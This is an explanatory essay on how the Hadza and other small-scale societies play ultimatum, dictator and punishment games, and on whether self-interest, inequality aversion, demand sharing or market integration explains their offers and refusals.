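Some economists and anthropologists think that human cooperation depends on strong reciprocity, a tendency to reward cooperators and punish cheats at a personal loss, even with nothing to gain later. This tendency could plausibly have begun with food sharing among hunter-gatherers. Marlowe reasoned that if strong reciprocity sustains Hadza sharing, the Hadza should split the stake equally in the games, punish people who are stingy towards them, and punish people who are stingy towards others.

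The Hadza clearly did the second but not the first. To check the third, Marlowe ran the third-party punishment game with 27 groups of three. The third player had five coins and could give one back to Marlowe to take three from the first player.

Only 27 percent of third players said they would punish someone who gave nothing, and even that is probably too high, because several players thought that handing over a coin was a kind of bet that might bring them more money. Seven of the first twelve chose to punish, but none of the next fourteen did after Marlowe began making sure that everyone understood they would not get the coin back. Most could not see why they should pay to hurt a person who had done nothing to them.

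He says this fits what he sees in camp. When he asked Hadza what they would do about somebody lazy or stingy, they usually answered, "We move away from them." They dislike confrontation and have trouble acting together even when they all stand to gain. For example, they agree to keep neighbouring farmers and herders off their land, and then some of them go straight out to trade with those neighbours or beg from them.

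Marlowe also rules out tit-for-tat, a simpler kind of reciprocity in which a person cooperates at first and then copies what the other did. A tit-for-tat player should open with a fair offer, and half is the only split that nobody can call unfair, but Hadza proposers offered one coin.

Marlowe's own explanation relies only on self-interest and a lack of wealth. Hunting depends heavily on luck, so on many days even the best hunter in camp has no food while somebody else does, and he benefits from insisting that others share. Marlowe argues that people in that position should want to keep what they have, want others to share with them, and see no reason to pay to punish someone who has cheated a stranger.

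The refusals are the weak point in the case that the Hadza are selfish. A selfish responder would take a single coin, but these responders turned it down even though nobody in the game could learn of their anger and reward it later. Marlowe answers that one coin may not be better than none if it leaves the other person with nine, because evolution rewards doing better than one's rivals. But caring about being behind is a social preference, since it means caring about someone else's payoff. This motive is different from fairness, and less attractive, but it is still outside the textbook idea of self-interest. His evidence counts strongly against third-party punishment as the basis of Hadza sharing and much less strongly for plain selfishness.

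His argument also assumes that the games tell us something about food. He concedes that money is not food, but notes that coins can be hidden and that the Hadza often hide food when they can. The games in the covered car may therefore show what people would do with meat if nobody could see it. The Aché foragers of Paraguay complicate this, because they also share meat widely but made generous offers.

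### Twelve tokens and a photograph

In all three of Marlowe's games, the first player can only give. In a real camp, the person without food usually starts the exchange by asking for some. Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025) designed a game that includes such requests, described in *The 'I' in Egalitarianism* (PNAS Nexus, February 2026). The lead author is the anthropologist Kristopher Smith, not Natalie Smith of the Machiguenga studies.

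Researchers tested 117 Hadza adults in 2019. They visited 11 camps according to *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*, a press release from Smith's university, Washington State, but nine according to Dolan (2026), in *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers*. Dolan, who describes the procedure most fully, says that each person played in private, away from the camp. Players saw a photograph of themselves beside a face-down photograph of a real campmate, whose identity they did not know. Twelve tokens lay between the photographs, each worth one dried banana chip.

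A coin flip decided whether a player began with eight tokens and their campmate with four, or the reverse. The player could then give tokens, take tokens or leave the split unchanged, and the campmate had no say. In either case, moving two tokens would make the split equal.

| | Started with 8 | Started with 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave tokens to the campmate | 41% | about 20% |
| Took tokens from the campmate | 30% | 59% |

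The researchers reported three of these numbers directly. The figure of about 20 percent follows from Dolan's statement that people gave in roughly 31 percent of all decisions and took in 43 percent. This result is odd if people are purely self-interested, since these people were already behind and made themselves worse off.

The most common choice was to take everything. Players did this in just over 21 percent of decisions, according to the university's press release. A purely selfish player would always take everything, whether he started with the larger or the smaller share, so nearly four in five decisions went against the self-interest prediction. Smith and colleagues say that few participants were wholly self-interested and that most did not aim for equality. Most tolerated an unequal division when they had the larger share but objected when they had the smaller.

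In 2019 men were more likely than women to give when they were ahead. Marlowe had seen a similar gap in his 2002 dictator game, where men gave 31 percent and women 18, but with 31 players he could not rule out chance. The gap fits his report that more of the food women gather stays within the household. The results for age agree less well, since younger people gave more readily in 2019 but older people made the larger ultimatum offers in 2002. These two findings may not conflict, though, because ultimatum offers reflect both generosity and caution about refusal, and age made no difference in Marlowe's dictator game.

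Stibbard-Hawkes explained to Dolan that everyone was playing the same game, in which they could divide twelve tokens however they liked. Someone who cared only about the final division, whether from greed or love of equality, should therefore have made the same choice from either starting position. But the players' choices differed with their starting position, and on average the final division came close to the equality of real Hadza food sharing only among people who had started behind.

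Smith and colleagues take this as evidence that taking, more than giving, produces equality. But the averages are also consistent with people simply preferring not to move tokens very far from where they find them. In that case, those who start with eight would tend to end up ahead, and those who start with four would end up closer to even. The averages also hide variation among players who started behind, some of whom took far more than two tokens while others took none.

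### Demand sharing

Smith and colleagues had in mind what anthropologists call demand sharing, in which people who have less ask for a share, or take one, and those who have more give way. Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026) quotes an example from Stibbard-Hawkes: "Well, you've got a lot – you should give me some." Usually one person makes the demand of another face to face, without appealing to a rule or a leader. If everyone with less does this to everyone with more, food spreads out evenly even though nobody set out to make things equal.

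Thomson and colleagues describe tolerated theft, a theory of why the person with the food gives in. A hunter who has killed a large animal can eat only so much of it before it spoils. Once he is full, another kilo of meat is worth little to him but a great deal to a hungry neighbour, who will therefore press harder to get it than the hunter will to keep it. The hunter loses less by giving up the meat than by quarrelling over it. People also denounce those who refuse as stingy and keep asking them.

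This helps explain the low offers. In the dictator and ultimatum games nobody can ask for a share, so the pressure that normally moves food around a camp is missing. A Hadza proposer alone in a car with ten coins is like a man who has found honey and met no one on the way home. Responders in the ultimatum game can reject a stingy offer, which leaves both players with nothing, but they can't demand a bigger share.

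The theory is less certain than its fit with the games suggests. People share food for several reasons at once, and Thomson and colleagues list helping relatives, repaying favours and pursuing status alongside meeting demands. *Food Sharing among Hadza Hunter-Gatherer Children* describes midday meals at which Hadza children hand out food as they please with no adult watching. Stibbard-Hawkes also co-wrote much of the recent work that stresses demands, including the 2019 experiment and the comparison by Thomson and colleagues, so agreement among these publications is not independent confirmation.

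### Schooling, wages and a warning

Smith and colleagues also asked players about their schooling, paid work and familiarity with the national Swahili culture. Those with more exposure to life outside Hadza country were more willing to accept having less than their campmate. In Spokane Public Radio's *Are people wired to be greedy or generous?* (2026), Smith called it ironic that this leads to more inequality, because people who have less no longer take. Stibbard-Hawkes told Dolan the effect was "only modest".

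According to the university's press release, people with more exposure were also less likely to take when they already had more. If they took less whether they started with more or less, they may have learned to treat other people's property as off limits, which would make them more tolerant of inequality. The study cannot show that exposure caused the difference, since people who go to school or look for paid work may already have differed from their neighbours.

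What people are dividing probably matters too. Stibbard-Hawkes told Baylor that the Hadza expect others to share hunted meat but have very different ideas about cash and grain. Marlowe's players divided cash and the 2019 players divided dried banana chips, so neither experiment tested how the Hadza share meat.

Some news coverage of the 2019 study concluded that Hadza equality is a myth. Stibbard-Hawkes objected in his interview with Dolan: "This isn't what I'm saying!" He thinks hunter-gatherers are, relatively speaking, very egalitarian, and that their food sharing leaves people more equal than many market societies do. He rejects the belief that they achieve this by being unusually generous. In *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) find no society equal in every respect, and propose calling a society egalitarian if its circumstances let most people secure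 their own food, status and independence. By that standard, a Hadza man who takes two tokens from a better-off campmate is behaving as an egalitarian, even if he takes all eight.

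## How did fifteen small-scale societies play, and does self-interest fit any of them?

To find out whether the Machiguenga result was a fluke, researchers had to run the game in more places and with more experimenters. In November 1997 a MacArthur Foundation research network brought twelve experienced fieldworkers (ten anthropologists, an economist and a psychologist) and several economists to UCLA for a three-day workshop. The group adapted the laboratory games for people who lived in remote places and could not read. The fieldworkers then ran the games, and everyone met again two years later to compare results.

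The first round of the cross-cultural project covered fifteen societies in twelve countries. Henrich and colleagues wanted some societies similar to the Machiguenga, to see whether the result would repeat, and others with very different ways of making a living. Three lived by foraging, six by clearing and planting gardens, four by herding and two by settled farming. 564 pairs played the ultimatum game for a stake worth at least a day's local wage. The fieldworkers also ran three dictator games and six public goods games.

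### Twelve fieldworkers and one game

Field conditions forced the researchers to vary the procedure. Some explained the rules to a group and others to one player at a time. Some gathered everyone in one place, while others went from house to house, sometimes over several weeks. Kim Hill explained the game to the Aché of Paraguay by comparing it to how they share the fat of a hunted animal. John Patton called his players in Ecuador to a *minga*, a communal work party. In Lamalera, a whaling community in Indonesia, Michael Alvard used packs of cigarettes instead of money so that the game would not look like gambling.

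Players also had to understand the game. When Francisco Gil-White first ran it in Mongolia, some people thought that accepting an offer meant taking money from him, and others did not believe he would really pay them. The published Mongolian results come from a second attempt, after much more explaining and testing.

Henrich and colleagues argue that differences in procedure do not explain the differences in play, because the two do not match and because most such changes in procedure have little effect on how students play. Their best evidence comes from fieldworkers who used the same procedure with more than one group. Patton's Quichua players offered 25 percent of the stake on average, while his Achuar players offered 43 percent. In Henrich's games, the average offer was 26 percent among the Machiguenga, 34 percent among the Mapuche of Chile and 48 percent among students at UCLA.

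The argument is weaker for the most generous groups. The two highest average offers came from Lamalera, where people divided cigarettes, and from the Aché, who had just heard the game compared to sharing meat. No other group played with cigarettes or heard about meat, so nobody can separate the effect of these procedures from that of the society. Still, the Quichua made the lowest offers of all, even though Patton had appealed to communal work.

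### What people offered and refused

The table gives results for most of the groups. The Sangu of Tanzania appear twice because some farm and others herd livestock, and responders in the two groups behaved differently.

| Group | Country and livelihood | Pairs | Average offer | Most common offer | Refusals | Refusals of offers of 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera | Indonesia, whaling and trade | 19 | 57% | 50% | 4 of 20 (invented offers) | 3 of 8 (invented offers) |
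| Aché | Paraguay, gardening and foraging | 51 | 48% | 50% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Shona | Zimbabwe, farming | 117 | 44% | 50% | 9 of 117 | 6 of 13 |
| Orma | Kenya, herding | 56 | 44% | 50% | 2 of 56 | no such offers |
| Au | Papua New Guinea, foraging and gardening | 30 | 43% | 30% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Sangu herders | Tanzania | 20 | 42% | 50% | 1 of 20 | 1 of 1 |
| Sangu farmers | Tanzania | 20 | 41% | 50% | 5 of 20 | 1 of 1 |
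| Tsimane | Bolivia, gardening and foraging | 70 | 37% | 50% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Mapuche | Chile, farming | 31 | 34% | 50% | 2 of 31 | 2 of 12 |
| Hadza | Tanzania, foraging | 55 | 33% | 20% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga | Peru, gardening | 21 | 26% | 15% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Quichua | Ecuador, gardening | 15 | 25% | 25% | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

The refusals in Lamalera call for caution because the responders were answering offers that nobody had made. To see how people there would respond to low offers, Alvard showed them twenty invented offers of between 10 and 50 percent instead of the real ones. A few other fieldworkers also included some invented low offers. The team later decided to stop deceiving players.

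One entry for the Aché differs from the published table, which lists 40 percent as their most common offer, made by 22 percent of proposers. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2004) report in *Overview and Synthesis* that 79 percent of Aché proposers offered either 40 percent or half. If 22 percent offered 40 percent, about 57 percent must have offered half, which would make half the most common offer.

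The groups' average offers range from 25 to 57 percent. Some accounts give 26 to 58 because the project's first report, *In Search of Homo Economicus* by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, gave slightly different figures for Lamalera and the Quichua. Students' average offers span about twelve percentage points, even counting Jerusalem's unusually low 36 percent, while those of the small-scale societies span 32.

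Small samples probably make this range look somewhat wider than it is. The highest average and the two lowest come from groups of 19, 21 and 15 pairs, and chance affects small samples more than large ones. But the gap between Lamalera and the Quichua is far too wide to be due to chance alone, and the larger samples also differ, with the Shona averaging 44 percent and the Hadza 33.

Offers also varied a lot within each society, which the averages don't show. Henrich and colleagues calculate that a proposer's society accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation in individual offers. So knowing that someone is Tsimane or Mapuche is a poor guide to what that person will offer, even though both groups differ from students on average.

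### Did responders accept any positive offer?

Henrich and colleagues conclude that the self-interest prediction about responders roughly held in about half the societies. They list seven groups whose responders rejected about 5% of offers or fewer: the Aché, Tsimane, Machiguenga, Quichua, Orma, Sangu herders and the Kazakhs of Mongolia.

In some of these groups, we can learn almost nothing from the low refusal rate about how people respond to low offers, because they received so few. Someone who would refuse a fifth of the money and someone who would take a single coin would both accept half. No Orma responder was offered 20 percent or less. Only one Sangu herder received a low offer, and that herder refused it.

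The evidence is much better where proposers made many low offers. Among the Tsimane, 47 percent of offers, or about 33, were for 30 percent of the stake or less, and responders accepted every one. If one Tsimane responder in ten refused such offers, 33 acceptances in a row would happen only about 3 percent of the time. The Quichua also accepted every offer in this range, but they received only about eight. If three Quichua responders in ten refused such offers, eight acceptances in a row would still happen about 6 percent of the time. The Machiguenga accepted nine out of ten offers of 20 percent or less.

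The Aché may belong with these three groups. Aché responders accepted all eight offers of 20 percent or less that Henrich and colleagues counted in their first report, including some that the experimenter had invented.

Self-interest therefore describes responders well in three or perhaps four of the fifteen societies. It clearly fails for the Hadza, the Sangu farmers, and the Au and their neighbours the Gnau in Papua New Guinea, who all refused offers at least as often as the Pittsburgh students. The Gnau refused ten of 25 offers. Au and Gnau responders turned down some offers of more than half, which a person who only wanted money would never do.

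### Did proposers offer what paid best?

Few people in any society offered the minimum, so the simplest self-interest prediction about proposers fails in all fifteen. A fairer test compares actual offers with the income-maximising offer, which takes the chance of refusal into account.

To find the income-maximising offer, Henrich and colleagues needed to know how likely responders were to refuse each amount. The raw data have gaps; for example, three people might offer 40 percent and nobody 35. The researchers therefore used logistic regression, a standard method, to fit a smooth curve to the refusals in each society, which gave an estimated chance of refusal for every possible offer. They could then find that offer as in the invented example with ten coins.

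These curves rest on very few refusals, only two among the Orma and one among the Machiguenga. Henrich and colleagues used bootstrapping to see how much chance might have affected the results. For the 21 Machiguenga pairs, for example, they drew 21 offers at random from the real ones, putting each back before drawing the next, so some offers came up several times and others not at all. They then drew a response to each offer, using the real frequencies. If responders had refused two out of three offers of 40 percent, any 40 percent offer in the new sample had a two-thirds chance of refusal. From the new sample they calculated a new average offer and a new income-maximising offer. They repeated this 1,000 times for each group.

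If proposers in a group offer the income-maximising amount on average, the average offer should fall below that amount in roughly half of the 1,000 samples, and almost never if they offer more. The last column of the table is used later to work out how pessimistic proposers would have had to be.

| Group | Average offer | Samples with the average below the income-maximising offer | Highest income-maximising offer in any sample |
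|---|---|---|---|
| Sangu farmers | 41% | 58.9% | – |
| Hadza | 33% | 25.5% | – |
| Pittsburgh students | 45% | 13.7% | – |
| Mapuche | 34% | 1.5% | 33% |
| Machiguenga | 26% | 1.2% | 25% |
| Shona | 44% | 0.0% | 40% |
| Orma | 44% | 0.0% | 40% |
| Sangu herders | 42% | 0.0% | 33% |
| Achuar | 43% | 0.0% | 30% |

Only the Sangu farmers and the Hadza offered roughly what a self-interested proposer would have offered. The other groups offered more. In their 2004 chapter, Henrich and colleagues estimated that the average Achuar offer was four times the income-maximising offer, and that the Sangu herders' average was 30 percent above it.

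Henrich and colleagues also conclude that the Pittsburgh students offered more than income maximisers would, contrary to the usual view that students' offers are close to the most profitable ones. That conclusion is too strong, because a result that turns up in 13.7 percent of samples is well within what most researchers would put down to chance.

The test also compares only averages, and a group can hit the right average without its members making the right offers. The Hadza averaged 33 percent, but their most common offers were 20 percent and half. The zeros in the table are also less certain than they look. Resampling only redraws the refusals that happened, so it cannot show how the Orma would have treated a very low offer. About 36 percent of the Machiguenga samples would contain no refusal, because the one real refusal was not drawn. Henrich and colleagues admit that they are much less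 sure of the income-maximising offers than of the average offers.

Eight societies are missing from the test. The Aché, Tsimane, Kazakhs and Quichua never refused an offer, so no rejection curve could be fitted. Among the Au, the Gnau and the Torguuds of Mongolia, refusals did not become consistently less common as offers rose. In Lamalera, the responders had not seen the real offers. The missing groups do not help the case for self-interest, though. The Tsimane accepted many small offers, so a Tsimane proposer could almost certainly have kept more than the 63 percent that proposers kept on average.

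No society fits both halves of the self-interest prediction. Hadza and Sangu farmer proposers offered about the amount that earned them the most, but responders in both groups often rejected offers. Tsimane, Quichua and Machiguenga responders accepted nearly every offer, but their proposers offered more than they had to.

### A sure 60 percent or a chance of 90

Self-interest could still explain large offers if proposers dislike risk. Henrich and colleagues give the example of a proposer who believes that responders will certainly accept 40 percent of the stake but have only a two-in-three chance of accepting 10 percent. If she offers 40 percent, she keeps 60 percent for sure. If she offers 10 percent, she has a two-in-three chance of keeping 90 percent, which also averages 60 percent. A selfish person who dislikes risk would therefore offer 40 percent.

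Economists describe this by assuming that each extra coin matters less than the one before. Henrich and colleagues set the value of a sum of money equal to that sum raised to a power, *r*. When *r* is 1, a person cares only about the average payoff, and the further *r* falls below 1, the more the person dislikes risk. When *r* is one half, the sure 60 percent is worth 0.77 and the gamble 0.63. For each group, they looked for the value of *r* that would make the group's average offer the best choice for a selfish proposer.

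The offers of the Hadza and the Sangu farmers can be explained without risk aversion, because they were already close to the income-maximising ones. Explaining the other groups' offers by self-interest requires implausibly strong risk aversion. The Shona were the least extreme of these groups, but a person as cautious as their offers imply would value an even chance of nine dollars at only four cents, and could hardly plant a field. This corresponds to an *r* of about 0.13. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had estimated 0.81 from risky choices in the laboratory, and a person with that value would want about $3.80 in place of the gamble.

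Henrich and colleagues also measured attitudes to risk among the Mapuche and the Sangu by offering them real choices between gambles. People who disliked risk more did not make higher offers. In both societies the players on the whole liked risk, whereas the explanation requires them to dislike it.

The direct measurement is better evidence because it does not depend on the estimated refusal curves. For some groups, those curves are so imprecise that a normal dislike of risk fits the data almost as well as an absurd one. So risk aversion may partly explain the offers in a few places, but it is a poor general explanation.

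### Expecting the worst

Proposers had never seen the refusal rates in the table, so they did not know the odds that responders would refuse an offer. Many people avoid acting on unknown odds, a tendency economists call ambiguity aversion. A proposer with this tendency might assume the worst about responders and offer enough to be safe.

Henrich and colleagues also used the 1,000 samples to test this idea. Each sample gives a slightly different income-maximising offer, so together they give a range of beliefs that a proposer might reasonably hold about responders. Proposers in six groups would need to hold the most pessimistic of these beliefs for their real offers to be the most profitable. The highest income-maximising offer in any Machiguenga sample was 25 percent, while the average real offer was 26 percent. For the Mapuche, the figures were 33 and 34 percent. Proposers played as though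 they had guessed the largest offer that anyone might refuse, assumed that the responder would certainly refuse it, and offered slightly more.

This explanation fits the Machiguenga and the Mapuche well, and it fits tolerably for the Shona and the Orma, whose average offers were about four points above the most pessimistic estimate. It fits the Sangu herders and the Achuar less well. Their average offers exceeded that estimate by roughly nine and thirteen points, so even extreme pessimism leaves a good part of what they offered unexplained.

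Mapuche proposers' comments after the game support the idea. Few mentioned fairness. Most said they had feared a refusal, and even some who offered more than half worried about the rare spiteful person who would reject an equal split.

If pessimism is the right explanation, self-interest could still be the motive, because people who care only about money could have made most of these offers. The self-interest prediction would still fail, because it also requires proposers to know that responders will accept anything. The pessimism itself would need explaining, since the Machiguenga had lived among their responders for years, and at least those who offered half were sure that people would have accepted less.

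The explanation is also very hard to refute, since a pessimistic enough belief about responders can justify almost any offer. Experimenters could test it by asking proposers what they expected, or by taking away the responder's right to refuse and seeing whether people still give.

### Gifts that nobody could refuse

The dictator game removes the fear of refusal, and fieldworkers ran it in three of the fifteen societies.

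| Group | Average gift in the dictator game | Average offer in the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| Orma | 31% | 44% |
| Tsimane | 32% | 37% |
| Hadza | 20% | 33% |

Fear of refusal may account for the difference between the two columns, which is thirteen points for the Orma and the Hadza and five for the Tsimane, but it can't account for the rest of what proposers gave. The Tsimane result is the strongest evidence of this. Tsimane proposers seem to have had little fear of refusal, since they gave nearly as much when refusal was impossible, and little reason for any, since responders never refused an offer.

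Students give about as much on average, but many of them give nothing. According to the first report, no Tsimane player gave nothing, and the most common gift was 25 percent. Among the Orma the most common gift was half, followed by 20 percent. Henrich and colleagues later wrote that few or none of the players in the three societies gave zero, but this is doubtful for the Hadza, because zero was among their popular choices in the first report. Non-student adults in industrialised countries give more than any of these groups, averaging 40 to 50 percent.

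The results of the public goods games were consistent with those of the dictator games. The Machiguenga contributed the least and the Aché the most, with an average of 65 percent. The Machiguenga were the only small-scale group in which more than one player in twenty contributed nothing.

The fieldworkers could see every gift, though, and many had known the players for years, as Marlowe had known the Hadza. Some of the giving may have been meant to impress the fieldworkers.

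### From a day's wage to a year's income

If the stakes are small, players lose little money by making a generous offer or by rejecting a low one in anger. A responder who refuses a fifth of a day's wage gives up about an hour and a half of pay.

In 2005 Henrich and colleagues wrote that concerns about the size of the stake "have now largely been put to rest". They relied partly on Cameron's games in Yogyakarta, where offers barely changed when the stakes were much higher. Cameron explains why offers might hold steady even if responders become more willing to accept low ones. A responder loses more money by refusing when the stake is higher, so a proposer can get away with offering a smaller share. But the proposer also has more to lose from a refusal, and may prefer to play safe. Cameron's proposers did become more careful. In the group that moved up to the highest stake, nine of 37 offered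 less than a fifth in the low-stakes round, and only three did when the stake was forty times as large.

This caution made it hard to learn anything about responders. In the second round, Cameron's responders accepted 69 percent of offers at the lowest stake and about 90 percent at both higher stakes, but the offers they received also differed. In a 1995 working paper, Cameron concluded that responders were just as willing to refuse a given percentage of the stake at high stakes as at low ones, but by 1999 she thought they were somewhat less willing.

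Steffen Andersen, Uri Gneezy, John List and two colleagues got around the problem in an experiment in villages in north-east India, reported in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*. They varied the stake a thousandfold, up to about a year's income, and nudged proposers towards low offers. A blog summary, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games* (2015), gives some of the results. As the stake rose, proposers offered a smaller percentage but a larger sum. Responders refused more than a quarter of the offers when the stake was about a month's income, but only one offer in 24 when it was a year's income.

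Responders therefore stop refusing only when refusal costs them a great deal. Someone who refuses a tenth of a year's income gives up about five weeks' earnings. We can learn less about proposers from the experiment, because the instructions encouraged them to make low offers. As the blog summary points out, the experiment also raises an ethical question, because its design made it more likely that some poor villagers would go home without a sum they could have lived on for months.

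The Indian results limit what the first round's refusals show. Most groups in that round played for about a day's wage, so we learn that people will give up a small sum to turn down a bad offer, but not that they would give up a large one. The Indian results also make the acceptances more impressive, because Tsimane and Machiguenga responders took low offers when refusing would have cost them very little, and higher stakes would only have given them more reason to accept.

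Two first-round sites did use larger stakes, and players at neither were especially selfish. In Lamalera, the stake was worth ten days' wages, yet proposers made the highest offers and responders refused three of the eight lowest invented offers. The Kazakhs and Torguuds played for eight days' wages and offered 36 and 35 percent on average. The evidence is slight, since each of these two Mongolian groups had only ten pairs, but it doesn't suggest that a stake of a week or two's wages makes people play as the textbook predicts.

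### One dislike of inequality in three games

Barr, Wallace and colleagues (2009), in *Homo Æqualis*, tested whether a simple motive other than self-interest, a dislike of unequal outcomes, could explain how people played the dictator, ultimatum and third-party punishment games. They used data from the second round of the project, which the team ran because critics of the first had complained that procedures varied and refusals were rare. The fieldworkers now followed one script, invited adults at random and asked responders in advance whether they would accept each of the eleven possible offers, from nothing to the whole stake. The fifteen communities included American students and workers in Accra, the capital of Ghana, as well as small-scale societies.

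In their model, a player values his own money but is less satisfied when the two players receive different amounts. If the stake is 1 and the players receive *x* and *y*, the first player's satisfaction is *x* − (*a*/4)(*x* − *y*)², where *a* measures how much he dislikes inequality. When *a* is zero, he cares only about his own money, as in the textbook model. Because the difference is squared, a large gap bothers him much more than a small one.

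A dictator with this outlook weighs each coin she gives up against the inequality it removes. If *a* is 1 or less, she gives nothing. If *a* is greater than 1, she gives 1/2 − 1/(2*a*), which approaches half as *a* grows but never reaches it. A responder refuses an offer when the inequality would bother him more than the money would please him, because a refusal leaves both players equal, with nothing. The table shows the results when both players have the same *a*.

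| Dislike of inequality (*a*) | Gift in the dictator game | Smallest offer a responder accepts | Offer in the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 13% | 13% |
| 2 | 25% | 19% | 25% |
| 5 | 40% | 27% | 40% |

A proposer with an *a* of 1 would like to give nothing, but offers 13 percent because the responder would refuse anything less. A proposer with an *a* of 2 offers 25 percent because she wants to, regardless of the threat of refusal. Barr and colleagues suggest that this may be why first-round proposers so often offered more than the income-maximising amount.

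The model predicts giving well. Across the fifteen communities, average dictator gifts ranged from 26 to 47 percent, and communities that gave more in that game also offered more in the ultimatum game, almost one for one. Individuals also behaved as predicted. Players who gave at least 20 percent in the dictator game averaged 42 percent there and 41 percent in the ultimatum game, so the threat of refusal did not raise their offers. About one in seven players gave nothing or 10 percent in the dictator game, and their average rose from 6 percent there to 29 percent in the ultimatum game.

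Some of this agreement may come from the design. Nearly everyone played the dictator game and then the ultimatum game in the same session, which would encourage them to repeat their first choice. People who gave the least in the first game also had the most room to raise their offers in the second. The 23-point rise is large enough that fear of refusal probably explains much of it, but perhaps not all.

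The model predicts refusals poorly. It implies that people who give more should also demand more, but Barr and colleagues found no such relationship. The Tsimane gave 26 percent on average, so the model predicts that they should refuse anything below about 19 percent, but their average minimum was 7 percent. The Gusii, farmers in Kenya, gave 33 percent and should have refused anything below about 22 percent, but their average minimum was 38 percent. The model also implies that no offer should be refused, yet if every proposer had been paired with every responder in their own community, responders would have refused 14 percent of the offers. Among the Maragoli, another Kenyan farming people, they would have refused half.

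The statistical tests were more favourable, and Barr and colleagues could reject the predicted link between gifts and minimum acceptable offers in only three societies. But with about thirty players in each role, a community's average is so uncertain that such a test could easily fail to reject a wrong theory. To account for the failures, Barr and colleagues suggest that societies also differ in how they regard vengeance, and that most dislike it while the Gusii approve. They had no separate evidence about vengeance among the Gusii, so this is a guess made to fit the results.

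The failure matches a pattern from the first round. A society's willingness to share money seems to be separate from its willingness to refuse a poor share. In both rounds, the Tsimane gave away about a quarter of the stake or more but accepted nearly any offer.

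## Do people offer more where they trade in markets?

In the first round, the Quichua offered about a quarter of the stake and the whalers of Lamalera more than half. Henrich and colleagues compared how people make a living and found higher average offers in societies where people traded more, and in those where making a living took more cooperation outside the family. The link with trade appeared again in the second round, which used better measures. Perhaps markets teach people to deal fairly with strangers. But within a single society, people who trade more usually don't offer more, and most of the evidence doesn't show whether trade causes higher offers.

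### Fieldworkers in a row

In their first report, Henrich and colleagues gave reasons to expect higher offers both where people cooperate more outside the family and where they trade more in markets. People who hunt whales together have to agree on how to divide the whale, while a family that grows its own food has little to divide with anyone else. People who often buy and sell get used to general rules for dealing with strangers, and a proposer in the ultimatum game is also dealing with a stranger.

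To test these ideas, the fieldworkers had to compare societies that nobody had measured in the same way, so they ranked them at a team meeting. They first discussed at length what each ranking should capture, then stood in a row, each representing the society he or she had studied. They compared their society with those of the people on either side and swapped places if the order looked wrong, until nobody needed to move. Abigail Barr, who ran the games with the Shona, had suggested the method.

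The researchers ranked the societies by payoffs to cooperation, or how much making a living depends on working with people outside the close family. The Machiguenga and the Tsimane ranked near the bottom. Lamalera ranked highest because a whaling canoe needs a crew of a dozen or more. The researchers also ranked the societies by market integration, or how much people depend on buying and selling. The Hadza ranked low because their lives would change little if markets disappeared, and the Orma ranked high because they often sell livestock and work for wages.

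The team also ranked the societies by social complexity (how many decisions people take above the level of the household), dealings with strangers, privacy and settlement size. Several of these rankings were nearly the same. The market ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with dealings with strangers, 0.91 with complexity and 0.73 with settlement size, where 1 is perfect agreement. Henrich and colleagues therefore averaged market integration, settlement size and complexity into a single market index. Societies that score high usually trade a lot, but they also tend to have large villages and leaders with authority over many families, so the index can't show which of these matters. Payoffs to cooperation had almost no correlation with the index (0.09), so the analysis could at least separate the effects of those two.

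### The fitted line

The researchers then looked for the straight line that best predicted each group's average offer from its two scores:

average offer = 0.261 + 0.021 × payoffs to cooperation + 0.012 × market index

The Machiguenga scored 1 for payoffs to cooperation and 4.5 on the market index, so the line predicts an offer of 0.261 + 0.021 + 0.054 = 0.336 of the stake, or about 34 percent. They offered 26 percent.

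| Group | Payoffs to cooperation | Market index | Predicted offer | Actual offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | 1 | 4.5 | 34% | 26% |
| Hadza | 4 | 1.25 | 36% | 33% |
| Lamalera | 7 | 9 | 52% | 57% |
| Quichua | 1 | 2 | 31% | 25% |
| Achuar | 1 | 2.5 | 31% | 43% |
| Orma | 2 | 9.25 | 41% | 44% |
| Kazakhs | 2 | 9.25 | 41% | 36% |

The line is close to the Hadza's actual offers and correctly puts Lamalera at the top. It is furthest off for the Achuar, who live alongside the Quichua in the same Ecuadorian community, often marry them, and have almost identical scores. John Patton paired players from the two groups at random, so proposers from both faced the same chance of refusal, but the Achuar still offered 18 points more than the Quichua. With only 14 or 15 proposers in each group, chance may explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it.

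Together the two scores explain 47 percent of the variation between groups' average offers, which is a lot for two crude rankings. They explain only about 6 percent of the variation in individual offers, because a proposer's society accounts for 12 percent of that variation.

The 2001 report gave a higher figure of 68 percent. It used the market ranking alone instead of the index, and slightly different average offers for a few groups. The 47 percent is also adjusted for the small number of societies and the use of two predictors. Without that adjustment it would be about 54 percent, so the adjustment explains at most a third of the gap. Henrich and Ensminger's *The Roots of Human Sociality*, the proposal for the second round, gives "more than 60%". The exact percentage doesn't deserve much weight, because modest changes to the data and the measure change it considerably.

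### How much can fifteen societies show?

The published significance levels are consistent with a line fitted to seventeen points, counting Sangu farmers and herders separately, and likewise the Shona in resettled and older villages. With so few points, one unusual group can have a large effect. Lamalera has the highest payoffs to cooperation, a high market index and the highest offers, and its players divided cigarettes. Refitting the line to the published scores and averages without Lamalera makes the two slopes only a little flatter, at about 0.017 and 0.010. But the scores then explain only about 26 percent of the variation in offers, and neither slope is quite statistically significant.

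Henrich and colleagues checked the result in three ways. They gave less weight to groups with few players, swapped each pair of neighbours in the rankings to imitate small mistakes, and allowed the relationship to be curved. None of these changed the result much. However, swapping neighbours only guards against small random errors. It can't detect a shared bias, such as a tendency to remember generous people as more cooperative. The rankings of social complexity had some protection against this, because the anthropologist Allen Johnson ranked the societies without knowing how they had played, and his ranking agreed closely with Henrich's. No one independent of the project ranked the societies on markets or cooperation.

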